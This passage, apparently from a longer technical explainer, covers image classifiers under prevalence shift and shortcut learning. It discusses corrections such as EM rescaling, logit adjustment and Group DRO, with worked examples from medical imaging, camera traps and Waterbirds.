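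The formula assumes that the classifier was calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the images it scores at 30% belong to the class. Neural networks often aren't calibrated. If a network gave the ragged mole 10% instead of 34%, the same correction would produce 68% instead of 91%. A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers use held-back images to choose one constant, then divide all the scores by it before the softmax step. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* points out that a high AUROC doesn't show that a classifier is calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images.

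### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A clinic or a ranger often doesn't know the new prevalence, and finding out by labelling images would defeat much of the purpose of having a classifier. But the classifier's own answers contain the information. The share of images it flags is

share flagged = π′ × recall + (1 − π′) × (1 − specificity),

and rearranging gives

π′ = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

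The ranger's fox classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%. After foxes make a den near the path, it flags 31% of the photos. The formula corrects this to (0.31 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 50%, the true share of photos with foxes in that example.

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes by solving a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, but it must tell the classes apart to some degree. If recall were 25% and the false positive rate 20%, the formula would divide by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would become an error of 20 points in the estimated prevalence. Every class that appears in use must also have appeared in training.

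Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities instead of the final labels, based on a standard statistical method called the EM algorithm. It starts from the old prevalence, rescales the probabilities of all the new images, and averages them to get a new estimate of prevalence. It then repeats the process with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. When one class fell to 10% of the test data, the EM estimate was 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1%. The confusion-matrix correction had almost no effect, since the network would have put almost exactly 18.1% of cases in that class without it. This is probably because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where it made few mistakes. Lipton and colleagues measure them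 on a held-back half of the data.

Saerens and colleagues then used three sets of medical records (tables of measurements, not images). They trained small networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data in which the rarer class made up 20% of cases.

| Test accuracy | No correction | Prevalence estimated by EM | True prevalence supplied | Always naming the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
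| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 80% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 80% |

Saerens and colleagues emphasise the gains, which reach 11 points. The last column, which isn't in their paper, makes the results look less impressive. On two of the three datasets, even the classifier given the true prevalence did slightly worse than the no-skill baseline. Well-calibrated probabilities could not have done worse than the baseline on average, so the networks' probabilities must have been poor, which is unsurprising after 100 training cases. Rescaling removed an error that the balanced training set had introduced, but it didn't make the networks better at recognising diabetes.

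Correcting for a change in base rates when none has occurred can slightly reduce accuracy. In the artificial data, when prevalence stayed at 50%, the EM correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Both papers recommend testing for a change first. Lipton and colleagues do this by comparing how often the classifier gives each label on old and new images. They also recommend collecting equal numbers of training images from each class when developers can choose the images but don't know where the classifier will be used.

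### Corrections during training

Developers who want a classifier to do equally well on every class often intervene earlier, during training. One method is to reweight the loss so that each image counts in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. In the melanoma example, each melanoma then counts as much as 19 benign moles. The 10 ragged melanomas count as much as 190 benign moles, and the best probability of melanoma for a ragged mole becomes 190/209, or 91%. Resampling pursues the same aim by showing the classifier rare images more often or common ones less often.

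The calculation works because the classifier can't tell the 29 ragged moles apart, but a large neural network usually can. It may learn each training photo individually and give every correct label a probability close to 1, which leaves hardly any loss to reweight. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that reweighting the loss affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded with further passes through the data as long as the network could separate the training classes. Some techniques that restrain a network's weights brought part of the effect back, but Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because developers have no principled way to choose how much restraint gives the right weighting.

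Logit adjustment avoids this problem by changing the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax step. Menon and colleagues subtract τ × log πᵢ from each class's logit, and they let developers tune τ because networks are often uncalibrated. With τ = 1, the adjustment is equivalent to the formula of Saerens and colleagues with equal new prevalences. The ragged mole's log-odds of melanoma are log(10/19), or −0.64. Subtracting log(1/19), or −2.94, gives 2.30, which is again a probability of 91%.

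Their second version applies the offset inside the loss. During training, it adds τ × log πᵢ to the network's score for each class i. This lowers the scores of rare classes the most, so the network has to learn a larger margin between a rare class and a common one to compensate. Developers then drop the added term when the classifier is in use. Menon and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the best possible balanced accuracy. Several earlier methods lack that guarantee even with two classes.

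The training frequencies may be slightly wrong values for πᵢ. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a network has learned can differ from those in its training set, and estimates the learned frequencies from the network's predictions.

All of these methods trade accuracy on common classes for accuracy on rare ones, and they can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, thinned so that the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Accuracy on the rarest classes was 18.2% with resampling, 26.1% with logit adjustment, and 31.4% with both. But using both lowered accuracy on the most common classes to 48.7%, from 62.4% with logit adjustment alone, and gave the lowest overall accuracy of the three. Resampling already evens out the class frequencies,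 so subtracting their logarithms as well probably corrects for the same imbalance twice.

Class weights also can't add evidence that the images don't contain. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, about software that recognises genetic disorders from photos of faces. Their training set had 312 images of the most common disorder and 41 of the rarest. They added computer-generated faces to it and tested two classifiers on real patients. The overall accuracy of one, which also used class weights, rose from 89.2% to 90.2%, but its average accuracy across disorders peaked with fewer generated faces. The other classifier's overall accuracy rose more, from 68.8% to 74.3%, but it got worse on three of the ten disorders. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they used the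 same images to choose which version of each classifier to keep and to report its accuracy.

### When a class no longer looks the same

Every correction so far assumes that P(x given y) stays fixed, meaning a melanoma or a fox looks the same as before and only its frequency changes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this assumption is doubtful for rare classes even without any shift, because a few training images can't represent a class's full variety.

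The assumption is false for the ranger's winter photos. Foxes still make up 10% of the photos, but most now appear at night, and the classifier's recall drops from 60% to 30%, so it flags 4.8% of the photos instead of 7.8%. The formula for estimating prevalence still uses a recall of 60%, so it gives an estimate of 4.8% for foxes. Rescaling to that estimate lowers every fox score, and a fox that scored 60% now gets 41% and the label "no fox". The correction therefore makes the classifier miss more foxes than the 70% it was already missing.

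Correcting automatically for a change in prevalence can also be a mistake. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an American hospital that used software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, based on patient data rather than images. When COVID-19 arrived, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to switch the software off. An automatic prevalence correction would have counted the extra alerts as extra sepsis cases and raised the scores further.

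Some methods make the opposite assumption, that prevalence has stayed roughly the same and the images have changed. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents one that adjusts a classifier's outputs after a change of scanner or imaging procedure. If a camera suddenly flags fewer foxes, the two kinds of correction will give different results, and the number of flags can't show whether there are fewer foxes or the pictures have changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking whether the training images, reweighted to the estimated new frequencies, resemble the new images in their other features as well. They should if only prevalence has changed. The ranger's images would fail this check, because reweighting foxes against empty photos can't turn a mostly daytime set of foxes into a mostly night-time one. When the check fails,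 somebody has to label some new images.

### Prevalence shift in thirty medical tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of these ideas on medical images. It covers 30 classification tasks and varies the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, from 1 to 10. If a classifier trained on two equally common classes gives an image a 91% score for the class that later becomes rarer, then at a ratio of 10 the image is about equally likely to belong to either class.

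Godau and colleagues found that ignoring the change could cause three serious problems. The probabilities were no longer calibrated to the true frequencies, the old threshold for turning them into labels was no longer the best one, and the scores developers reported from the development data became a poor guide to performance in use. Godau and colleagues say that research has paid little attention to these effects and has concentrated on new training methods and network architectures.

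In their proposed workflow, developers estimate the prevalence at the place of use, recalibrate the classifier for it, and set the decision rule to match. They then judge the result by expected cost, which accounts for both prevalence and the costs of errors. None of this requires labelled images from the new site. The 2023 version left open how to estimate the prevalence. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds experiments on the same number of tasks and reports that prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. This is encouraging for hospitals that lack good local statistics, but, as with the night-time foxes, an estimate from unlabelled images is only as good as the assumption that each class looks the same at the new site as in the training data.

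Hospitals can also adjust the threshold by monitoring how many people the software flags. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes software that flagged women for further tests at two screening services. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than the researchers had intended. After they reset the thresholds, the figures fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC was 0.98 in the earlier study on stored images and in live use, so the software was still ranking the images well. The paper doesn't attribute the initial excess to prevalence, and a hospital can reset a threshold without knowing the cause. But the women who attended varied substantially from week to week, which makes it hard to tell a lasting change from a chance one when so few have cancer.

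### Rare concepts in web-scale training data

Since about 2021, many classifiers have learned from pictures and captions collected from the web instead of images labelled from a fixed list of classes. The best-known is CLIP, which learns to match images to text. To classify a photo, it compares the photo with phrases such as "a photo of a fox" and "a photo of a badger" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because nobody trains the model on labelled examples for the task, although its training data may include thousands of captioned pictures of foxes.

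In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five training datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and image-tagging software also detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

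Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data. Each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points, so if going from 100 examples to 1,000 produces a certain gain, repeating that gain takes 9,000 more examples. The trend held for every architecture and training collection tested. Removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images lowered accuracy but left the trend in place. The trend also held for models trained entirely on artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

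They also built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap seemed smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may be due more to difficulty than to rarity, since a tropical kingbird is easy to confuse with related species even with many photos. The main plots also average many concepts at each frequency, which hides how far individual concepts lie from the trend.

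Under Bayes' rule, rarity could lower accuracy in two ways. The model's prior might make it favor common names when it is uncertain, which rescaling can fix. Or the model might have seen too few wormsnakes to learn what they look like, in which case its estimate of P(x given y) is poor and only better training will help. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* They found that how often CLIP gives a label is only weakly related to how common that class was in training. CLIP's accuracy on a class also depends less on the class's frequency than an ordinary classifier's does, and this dependence weakens further as the training data grow.

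Wen and colleagues attribute CLIP's weaker bias towards common classes to the fact that it never has to choose among all the classes at once in training. It only has to match each image to the captions in the same batch. In one of their collections, a batch of 1,024 image-caption pairs covered only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. When a rare animal comes up, many of the common ones are absent, so training pushes the model less strongly towards them. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes as possible answers at each step. Its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

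The two papers are compatible. Rare concepts are harder for CLIP, as Udandarao and colleagues found, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a preference for common answers is only a small part of the reason. If so, logit adjustment would improve accuracy on the wormsnake only a little.

Later work studies combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on photos of objects that appeared separately in its training data but never together. The frequency of the individual objects still predicted CLIP's performance, but object frequency doesn't fully explain accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for concepts *a* and *b* is log[P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]. PMI is high for pairs that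 occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so a pair doesn't score highly just because both concepts are common. On artificial images that each paired an ImageNet object with another concept, CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI (a correlation of 0.99), with an 18% gap in accuracy, so whether CLIP recognised an object depended partly on what else was in the picture.

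## What does a classifier use when object and background usually go together?

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photos of cows and 1,000 of camels. 950 of the cows stand on grass and 50 on sand, while 950 of the camels stand on sand and 50 on grass. A program that labels a photo "cow" whenever it detects grass, and "camel" otherwise, gets 1,900 photos right, or 95%. If developers randomly split the photos into a training set and a test set, it will score about 95% on the test set too. But it would label every cow on a beach a camel. Measures that adjust for class imbalance don't expose the problem, because the two classes are equally common and the recall of each is 95%.

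Researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on training images and on test images from the same source but fails on images that differ systematically from them.

### Why a grass detector passes the test

A classifier that gives both answers a probability of 50% has an average loss of log 2, or 0.69 per photo. If it uses only the grass, it does best by giving the usual animal a probability of 95%, which lowers the loss to 0.20. So grass alone removes about 70% of the loss. Three-quarters of what remains comes from the 100 exceptional photos. The classifier could reduce that part by learning what a cow looks like or by memorising those 100 photos, and the training loss could be equally low either way. If every cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, the data would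 have given the classifier no reason to use the animal rather than the ground.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes the same process in large networks. Once a network fits the common cases confidently, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. The network then overfits the few cases where the shortcut fails.

Geirhos and colleagues use pictures of stars and moons to show why a random split can't reveal which rule a classifier has learned. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. A classifier could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. All three rules also work on test pictures from a random split, because those pictures follow the same pattern. The small network that Geirhos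 and colleagues trained had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. They note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. What a classifier learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. A million photos with the same 95% pattern would give a more precise estimate of the grass detector's accuracy, and the estimate would still be 95%.

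### When the shortcut was the hospital

In the best-known medical case, the shortcut was the difference in disease prevalence between sources of images. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The difference reflected both patients' health and how images were labelled. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the labelling software there counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

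They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together, and kept Indiana as a new site.

| Test images | AUROC of the jointly trained network |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (new site) | 0.815 |

The pooled score is far higher than the score at either hospital in the pool. A program could get a high pooled score without examining the lungs, just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one pneumonia image and one normal image. In about 74% of pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the normal one is from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, so the program ranks them equally, which counts as half correct. (These shares are reconstructed from the published results.) Together these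 pairs give an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this program.

The X-rays contained many clues to which hospital they came from. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough for it to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

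The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects a misleadingly high score on the pooled test rather than a failure in Indiana. The network's 0.815 in Indiana was slightly better than its score at either of the hospitals it was trained on, and better than the Indiana scores of networks trained at only one hospital (0.725 and 0.756). At a threshold that found 95% of the pneumonia images, the network correctly cleared 71% of normal images in the pooled test. With the threshold reset for each site, it cleared 23% both in Indiana and at NIH.

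Zech and colleagues also tested whether the shortcut does harm at a new site. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
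| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. The pooled scores clearly rose, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

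A classifier trained at a single hospital can still learn to rely on background cues. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network identified which of the two each of 6,254 test images came from without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the differences between the scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand.

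### Camera traps at new locations

A fixed wildlife camera photographs the same background for months, so its pictures are useful for studying shortcuts. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on such pictures, and it did much worse at new locations than at familiar ones. They also trained and tested a classifier on pictures cropped tightly around the animal to see how much of the drop came from the background.

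| Error rate, photos with animals only | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping halved the errors at all locations, but new locations still had more than twice as many as familiar ones. A crop still includes some vegetation around the animal and is affected by the lighting, camera angle and sensor quality, so it doesn't fully separate the animal from its setting.

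*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, using crops from the same cameras. The best model, WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife photos, had an error rate of 8.3% at familiar locations and 15.5% at new ones. The gap is smaller than in 2018, though the two sets of crops aren't identical. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with familiarity, because the photos from the new locations are probably harder. Three general-purpose models that had not trained on photos from either group of locations were also 4 to 7 points less accurate on the new ones.

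The same paper reports a much larger fall, from 84.8% to 16.2%, for a CLIP model trained on photos from the Serengeti and then tested on animals in the American Southwest. The species differ between the two places, so the fall reflects both new animals and new backgrounds. The original CLIP is a fairer comparison. It scored 34.7% on the same American photos, so training on African photos more than halved the model's accuracy on them.

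*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on cropped images from two regions of Japan and tested them on a third. With four networks, accuracy in Wakayama was 16 to 27 points below the average of the other two regions. The best network scored 97.5% in Mie, 95.5% in Shizuoka and 80.3% in Wakayama. Human experts agreed with each other about as often on the Wakayama images as on those from Shizuoka, so the labels don't seem to be the cause. But the regions also differ in which species are common, and this affects the errors. One classifier labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs in Wakayama as sika deer, the most common animal in the dataset, with probabilities of 0.97 to 0.99. The background and the base rates may both have contributed to these mistakes, and the test can't separate their effects.

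More photos from the same cameras may add little. Fergus trained a British classifier on 42,719 crops and another version on a tenth of them, and the two had similar accuracy on separately collected images. The full version had an average F1 score of 0.991 across species on held-back crops from its own archive, and 88.8% accuracy on the separate images. The accuracy figure also includes errors in finding the animal, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the shift alone.

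Even a fixed camera's background changes as plants grow and seasons pass. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on pictures of living things, at 546 cameras. Without local training, its balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. At 20 representative cameras, training the model further on the photos each camera had already taken lowered its average accuracy on later photos from 75.8% to 53.2%. A method that adjusted far fewer weights and corrected for class imbalance instead raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the first method's failure to both rare classes and changing conditions.

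### Testing the background on its own

A direct way to look for a shortcut is to remove the object and see whether a classifier can still name it. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes such an experiment on PlantVillage, a large collection of photos of healthy and diseased leaves. A model trained on just eight background pixels per photo identified the correct class 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

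They also describe tests on 13 collections of cancer pathology images, in which networks classified background regions without clinical content with up to 93% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the no-skill baseline. In a study of eight agricultural image collections, classification from patches that showed mostly background was more accurate than chance in six. Class imbalance explained only part of that result.

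The PlantVillage experiment shows that the background contains a good deal of information about the label, but not that a classifier trained on whole photos uses it, since the leaf is also in those photos. Testing such a classifier on background patches gives better evidence, but a classifier that can use the background may still rely on the leaf when one is present.

Inspecting a network doesn't yet establish whether it uses the object or the background. Dalal and colleagues searched five agricultural image collections for links between the activity of individual network units and measurable properties of background patches, such as texture. They confirmed 40.5% of the candidate links for sugarcane, where earlier tests had found moderate reliance on context, but only 19.2% for cassava, where reliance was high.

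### Worst-group accuracy

The opposite test keeps the object and changes the background. The most widely used dataset for this is Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photos and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of images for each combination of bird type and background.

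| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,018 | 642 |

The background matches the bird in 4,516 of the 4,756 training images, or 95%, as in the cow example, but in exactly half of the test images. A rule based only on the background would therefore score 95% on the training images and 50% on the test images.

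Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g).

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it gets every landbird on water wrong. An ordinary network does much better. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a baseline network pretrained on ImageNet, which averaged 90.2% accuracy and got 74.6% on its worst group. So it had learned a lot about birds but still made many more mistakes when the background was unusual.

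The gap can be far wider when the rare group is also rare in the test set. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. The same kind of network, trained to tell whether a person has blond hair, averaged 95.8% accuracy but classified only 30.6% of blond men correctly. Blond men appear in only 180 of the nearly 20,000 test images, so they barely affect the average. This small sample also gives the 30.6% a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

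### Balancing the groups

If developers know which group each training image belongs to, they can weight the images so that all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would then count as much as 62 landbirds on land. The background would match the bird in half of the weighted images, so a rule based on it would do no better than chance. As with class weights, this weighting has less effect on a large network that can memorise its training images.

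Several methods build on this idea. Group DRO gives the most weight to whichever group has the highest loss at that point in training. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of images with equal-sized groups. It relies on the finding that an ordinary network often represents both the bird and the background, and that its errors come mainly from how the last layer combines them. HSFM (Yazdan Parast et al.) also retrains only the last layer. It alters the network's internal representations of some training images so that training on them reduces errors on difficult held-out images. DDB uses an image generator to add pictures of the rare combinations.

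The next table gives each method's worst-group accuracy and average accuracy, in that order, from the comparison in *HSFM*. MetaShift is a small set of pet images in which the training cats are on sofas and beds and the training dogs are on benches and bicycles. All the test animals are on or near shelves.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% / 90.2% | 30.6% / 95.8% | 64.1% / 75.7% |
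| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 66.0% / 73.6% |
| DFR | 92.3% / 93.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 72.8% / 77.5% |
| DDB | 93.0% / 93.6% | 85.8% / 87.3% | 81.2% / 81.3% |
| HSFM | 93.1% / 94.0% | 89.2% / 90.6% | 77.2% / 77.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, all four methods remove most of the gap. They differ little on Waterbirds, where the oldest, Group DRO, comes within two points of the newest. On CelebA, they raise accuracy for blond men but lower average accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

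Group DRO hardly helps on MetaShift, probably because the training set contains no animals on shelves that it could give more weight. The Japanese camera traps present the same difficulty. When Inoshita and colleagues retrained a whole network with Group DRO, accuracy in Wakayama was 71.0%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training. When they retrained only the last layer, Group DRO narrowed the gap between Wakayama and the other regions by about 40%, but mostly because performance elsewhere got worse. The average F1 score rose only from 0.371 to 0.375 in Wakayama, while in Mie it fell from 0.536 to 0.430.

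Four groups is also an unusually simple case. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) used software to redraw photos in different artistic styles, producing 4,800 combinations of subject and style. Simple balancing remained competitive, but the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew. The method that ranks first on Waterbirds may therefore not be the best choice for a hospital whose images vary by scanner, ward, age and sex.

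### Generative classifiers

All the remedies in the table use group labels, at least to choose which version of the classifier to keep, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. Zech and colleagues' experience with the scanners suggests that people can easily miss one. Li and colleagues compared methods without using these labels. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%, and three established remedies scored between 28.9% and 32.9%. These figures are much lower than those in the table, partly because all the networks were trained from scratch rather than first on ImageNet.

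Li and colleagues' own approach, a generative classifier, reached 79.4%. It learns P(x given y), or what images of each class look like, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(y given x) instead of estimating it directly. They used diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. To classify a picture, they add random noise to it and have the model remove the noise, once assuming the picture shows a waterbird and once assuming it shows a landbird. They then choose the class that gives the smaller error. A model can't restore a whole picture if it has learned only what the water looks like, so its training continues to reward learning about the bird after it has learned the background.

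On microscope slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images, the method also beat ordinary training, with an accuracy of 90.8% compared with 78.3%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, only slightly above the 68.9% from simply balancing the classes, which gave higher overall accuracy. On a collection of online comments, a version for text raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classification is also slow because the model has to remove noise several times for every possible class, which is manageable for two kinds of bird but takes a lot of computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

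### When context is good evidence

One objection is that surroundings are often informative, so a classifier that ignored them would discard evidence. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that we recognise objects faster in their expected setting, although we cope much better than networks when it is missing.

Bayes' rule supports the objection. In the collection of cows and camels, grass is 19 times as common behind a cow as behind a camel. Suppose a blurred photo shows an animal on grass whose shape favours "camel" by 10 to 1. If shape and ground are independent within each class, the combined odds are 19 to 10 for "cow", a probability of 66%, so "cow" is the better answer for photos from that source. At a zoo where both animals live on grass, the ground carries no information, and the probability that the same photo shows a camel is 91%. Like a base rate, the background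 is good evidence as long as its relationship with the label holds. Average accuracy on CelebA fell because the classifier stopped using a clue that was still valid in most of the test images.

It also matters whether users can see and change the contextual information. SpeciesNet, which classifies wildlife photos from around the world, has a geographic filter that takes the country as a separate setting. Fergus set it to the United Kingdom, and someone in Kenya could set it to Kenya. When a network has learned the backgrounds of particular cameras, that information is in its weights, and users have no similar setting to turn it off.

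A clue can be reliable without helping doctors diagnose individual patients. An X-ray from Mount Sinai is more likely to show pneumonia, but this doesn't help doctors there tell one patient from another. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that learned to detect the tubes could do well at every hospital, since doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs this way, and still miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet. Testing it at a new hospital would not expose the shortcut unless the test included enough untreated patients.

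## Why are familiar objects misclassified in unusual poses?

Networks trained on ordinary photos often mislabel familiar objects in unusual poses, meaning orientations far from those in which people normally photograph them. For example, few photos show a school bus lying on its side after an accident, and networks often give it some other label, even against a plain grey background where the surroundings can't cause the error. Unusual poses are also rare in ordinary test sets, so failures on them barely affect test accuracy.

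### The views that photographers leave out

Vehicles and furniture are usually photographed from roughly their own level, because both they and most photographers stand on the ground. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a paper on estimating how everyday objects are oriented, gives some evidence of this. It reports that camera positions in ImageNet3D, a set of photos with labelled orientations, cluster sharply around the level of the object, with few views from high above or below. Models trained on a wider range of views did considerably worse on ImageNet3D. A model that defaults to a normal photographer's viewpoint when uncertain will usually be right on that dataset, just as a classifier that favours "benign" is usually right in a clinic where melanoma is rare.

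In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) attribute the same bias in ImageNet to the photographers' aesthetic habits. Collecting more such photos mostly adds more of the usual views.

Training on more varied images can also lower a network's score on an ordinary test. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) kept the number of training images fixed while increasing the number of combinations of object category and viewpoint. Accuracy improved significantly on combinations missing from the training set but fell on those included in it. A developer who chose between these networks by their accuracy on familiar combinations would therefore pick the one that is less accurate on unseen combinations.

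### Turning the picture and turning the object

A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so it tolerates some changes in an object's position. Its design provides no similar tolerance when the object turns.

Rotating a picture within its own plane by an angle θ moves the pixel at (x, y), measured from the centre, to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

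Rotating a picture within the image plane loses nothing except the corners, and rotating it back restores the original. Turning an object in depth, or out of the image plane, hides some surfaces and reveals others. Suppose a bus is 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and a distant camera photographs it from the side. If the bus turns by θ about its vertical axis, its apparent width becomes 12 cos θ + 2.5 sin θ metres. After a 10° turn the width is 12.3 metres, so the outline has hardly changed. After 90° it is 2.5 metres, and the side windows are out of sight. No rule for moving pixels could turn the side view into the front view, because the side view doesn't show the front.

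Networks recognise both the front and the side of a bus because photos of both are common. To recognise rarer views, they would have to apply what they have learned about other objects. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can do this in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual aircraft, showing between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the rest in only a narrow range. The more aircraft a network had seen in every orientation, the better it recognised the others in new orientations, but only when the new orientation was a familiar view rotated within the image plane. The pattern held across four network designs and also appeared with cars and abstract block shapes.

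Cooper and colleagues measured how close a turn is to an in-plane one. Any two orientations of an object differ by a single rotation about some axis. If ê is the direction of that axis and c is the direction in which the camera points, both of length 1, then

|c · ê|

is 1 for a rotation within the image plane and 0 when the axis lies flat in that plane. They combined this with the size of the turn and the similarity of the object's silhouettes to predict which new orientations a network would recognise.

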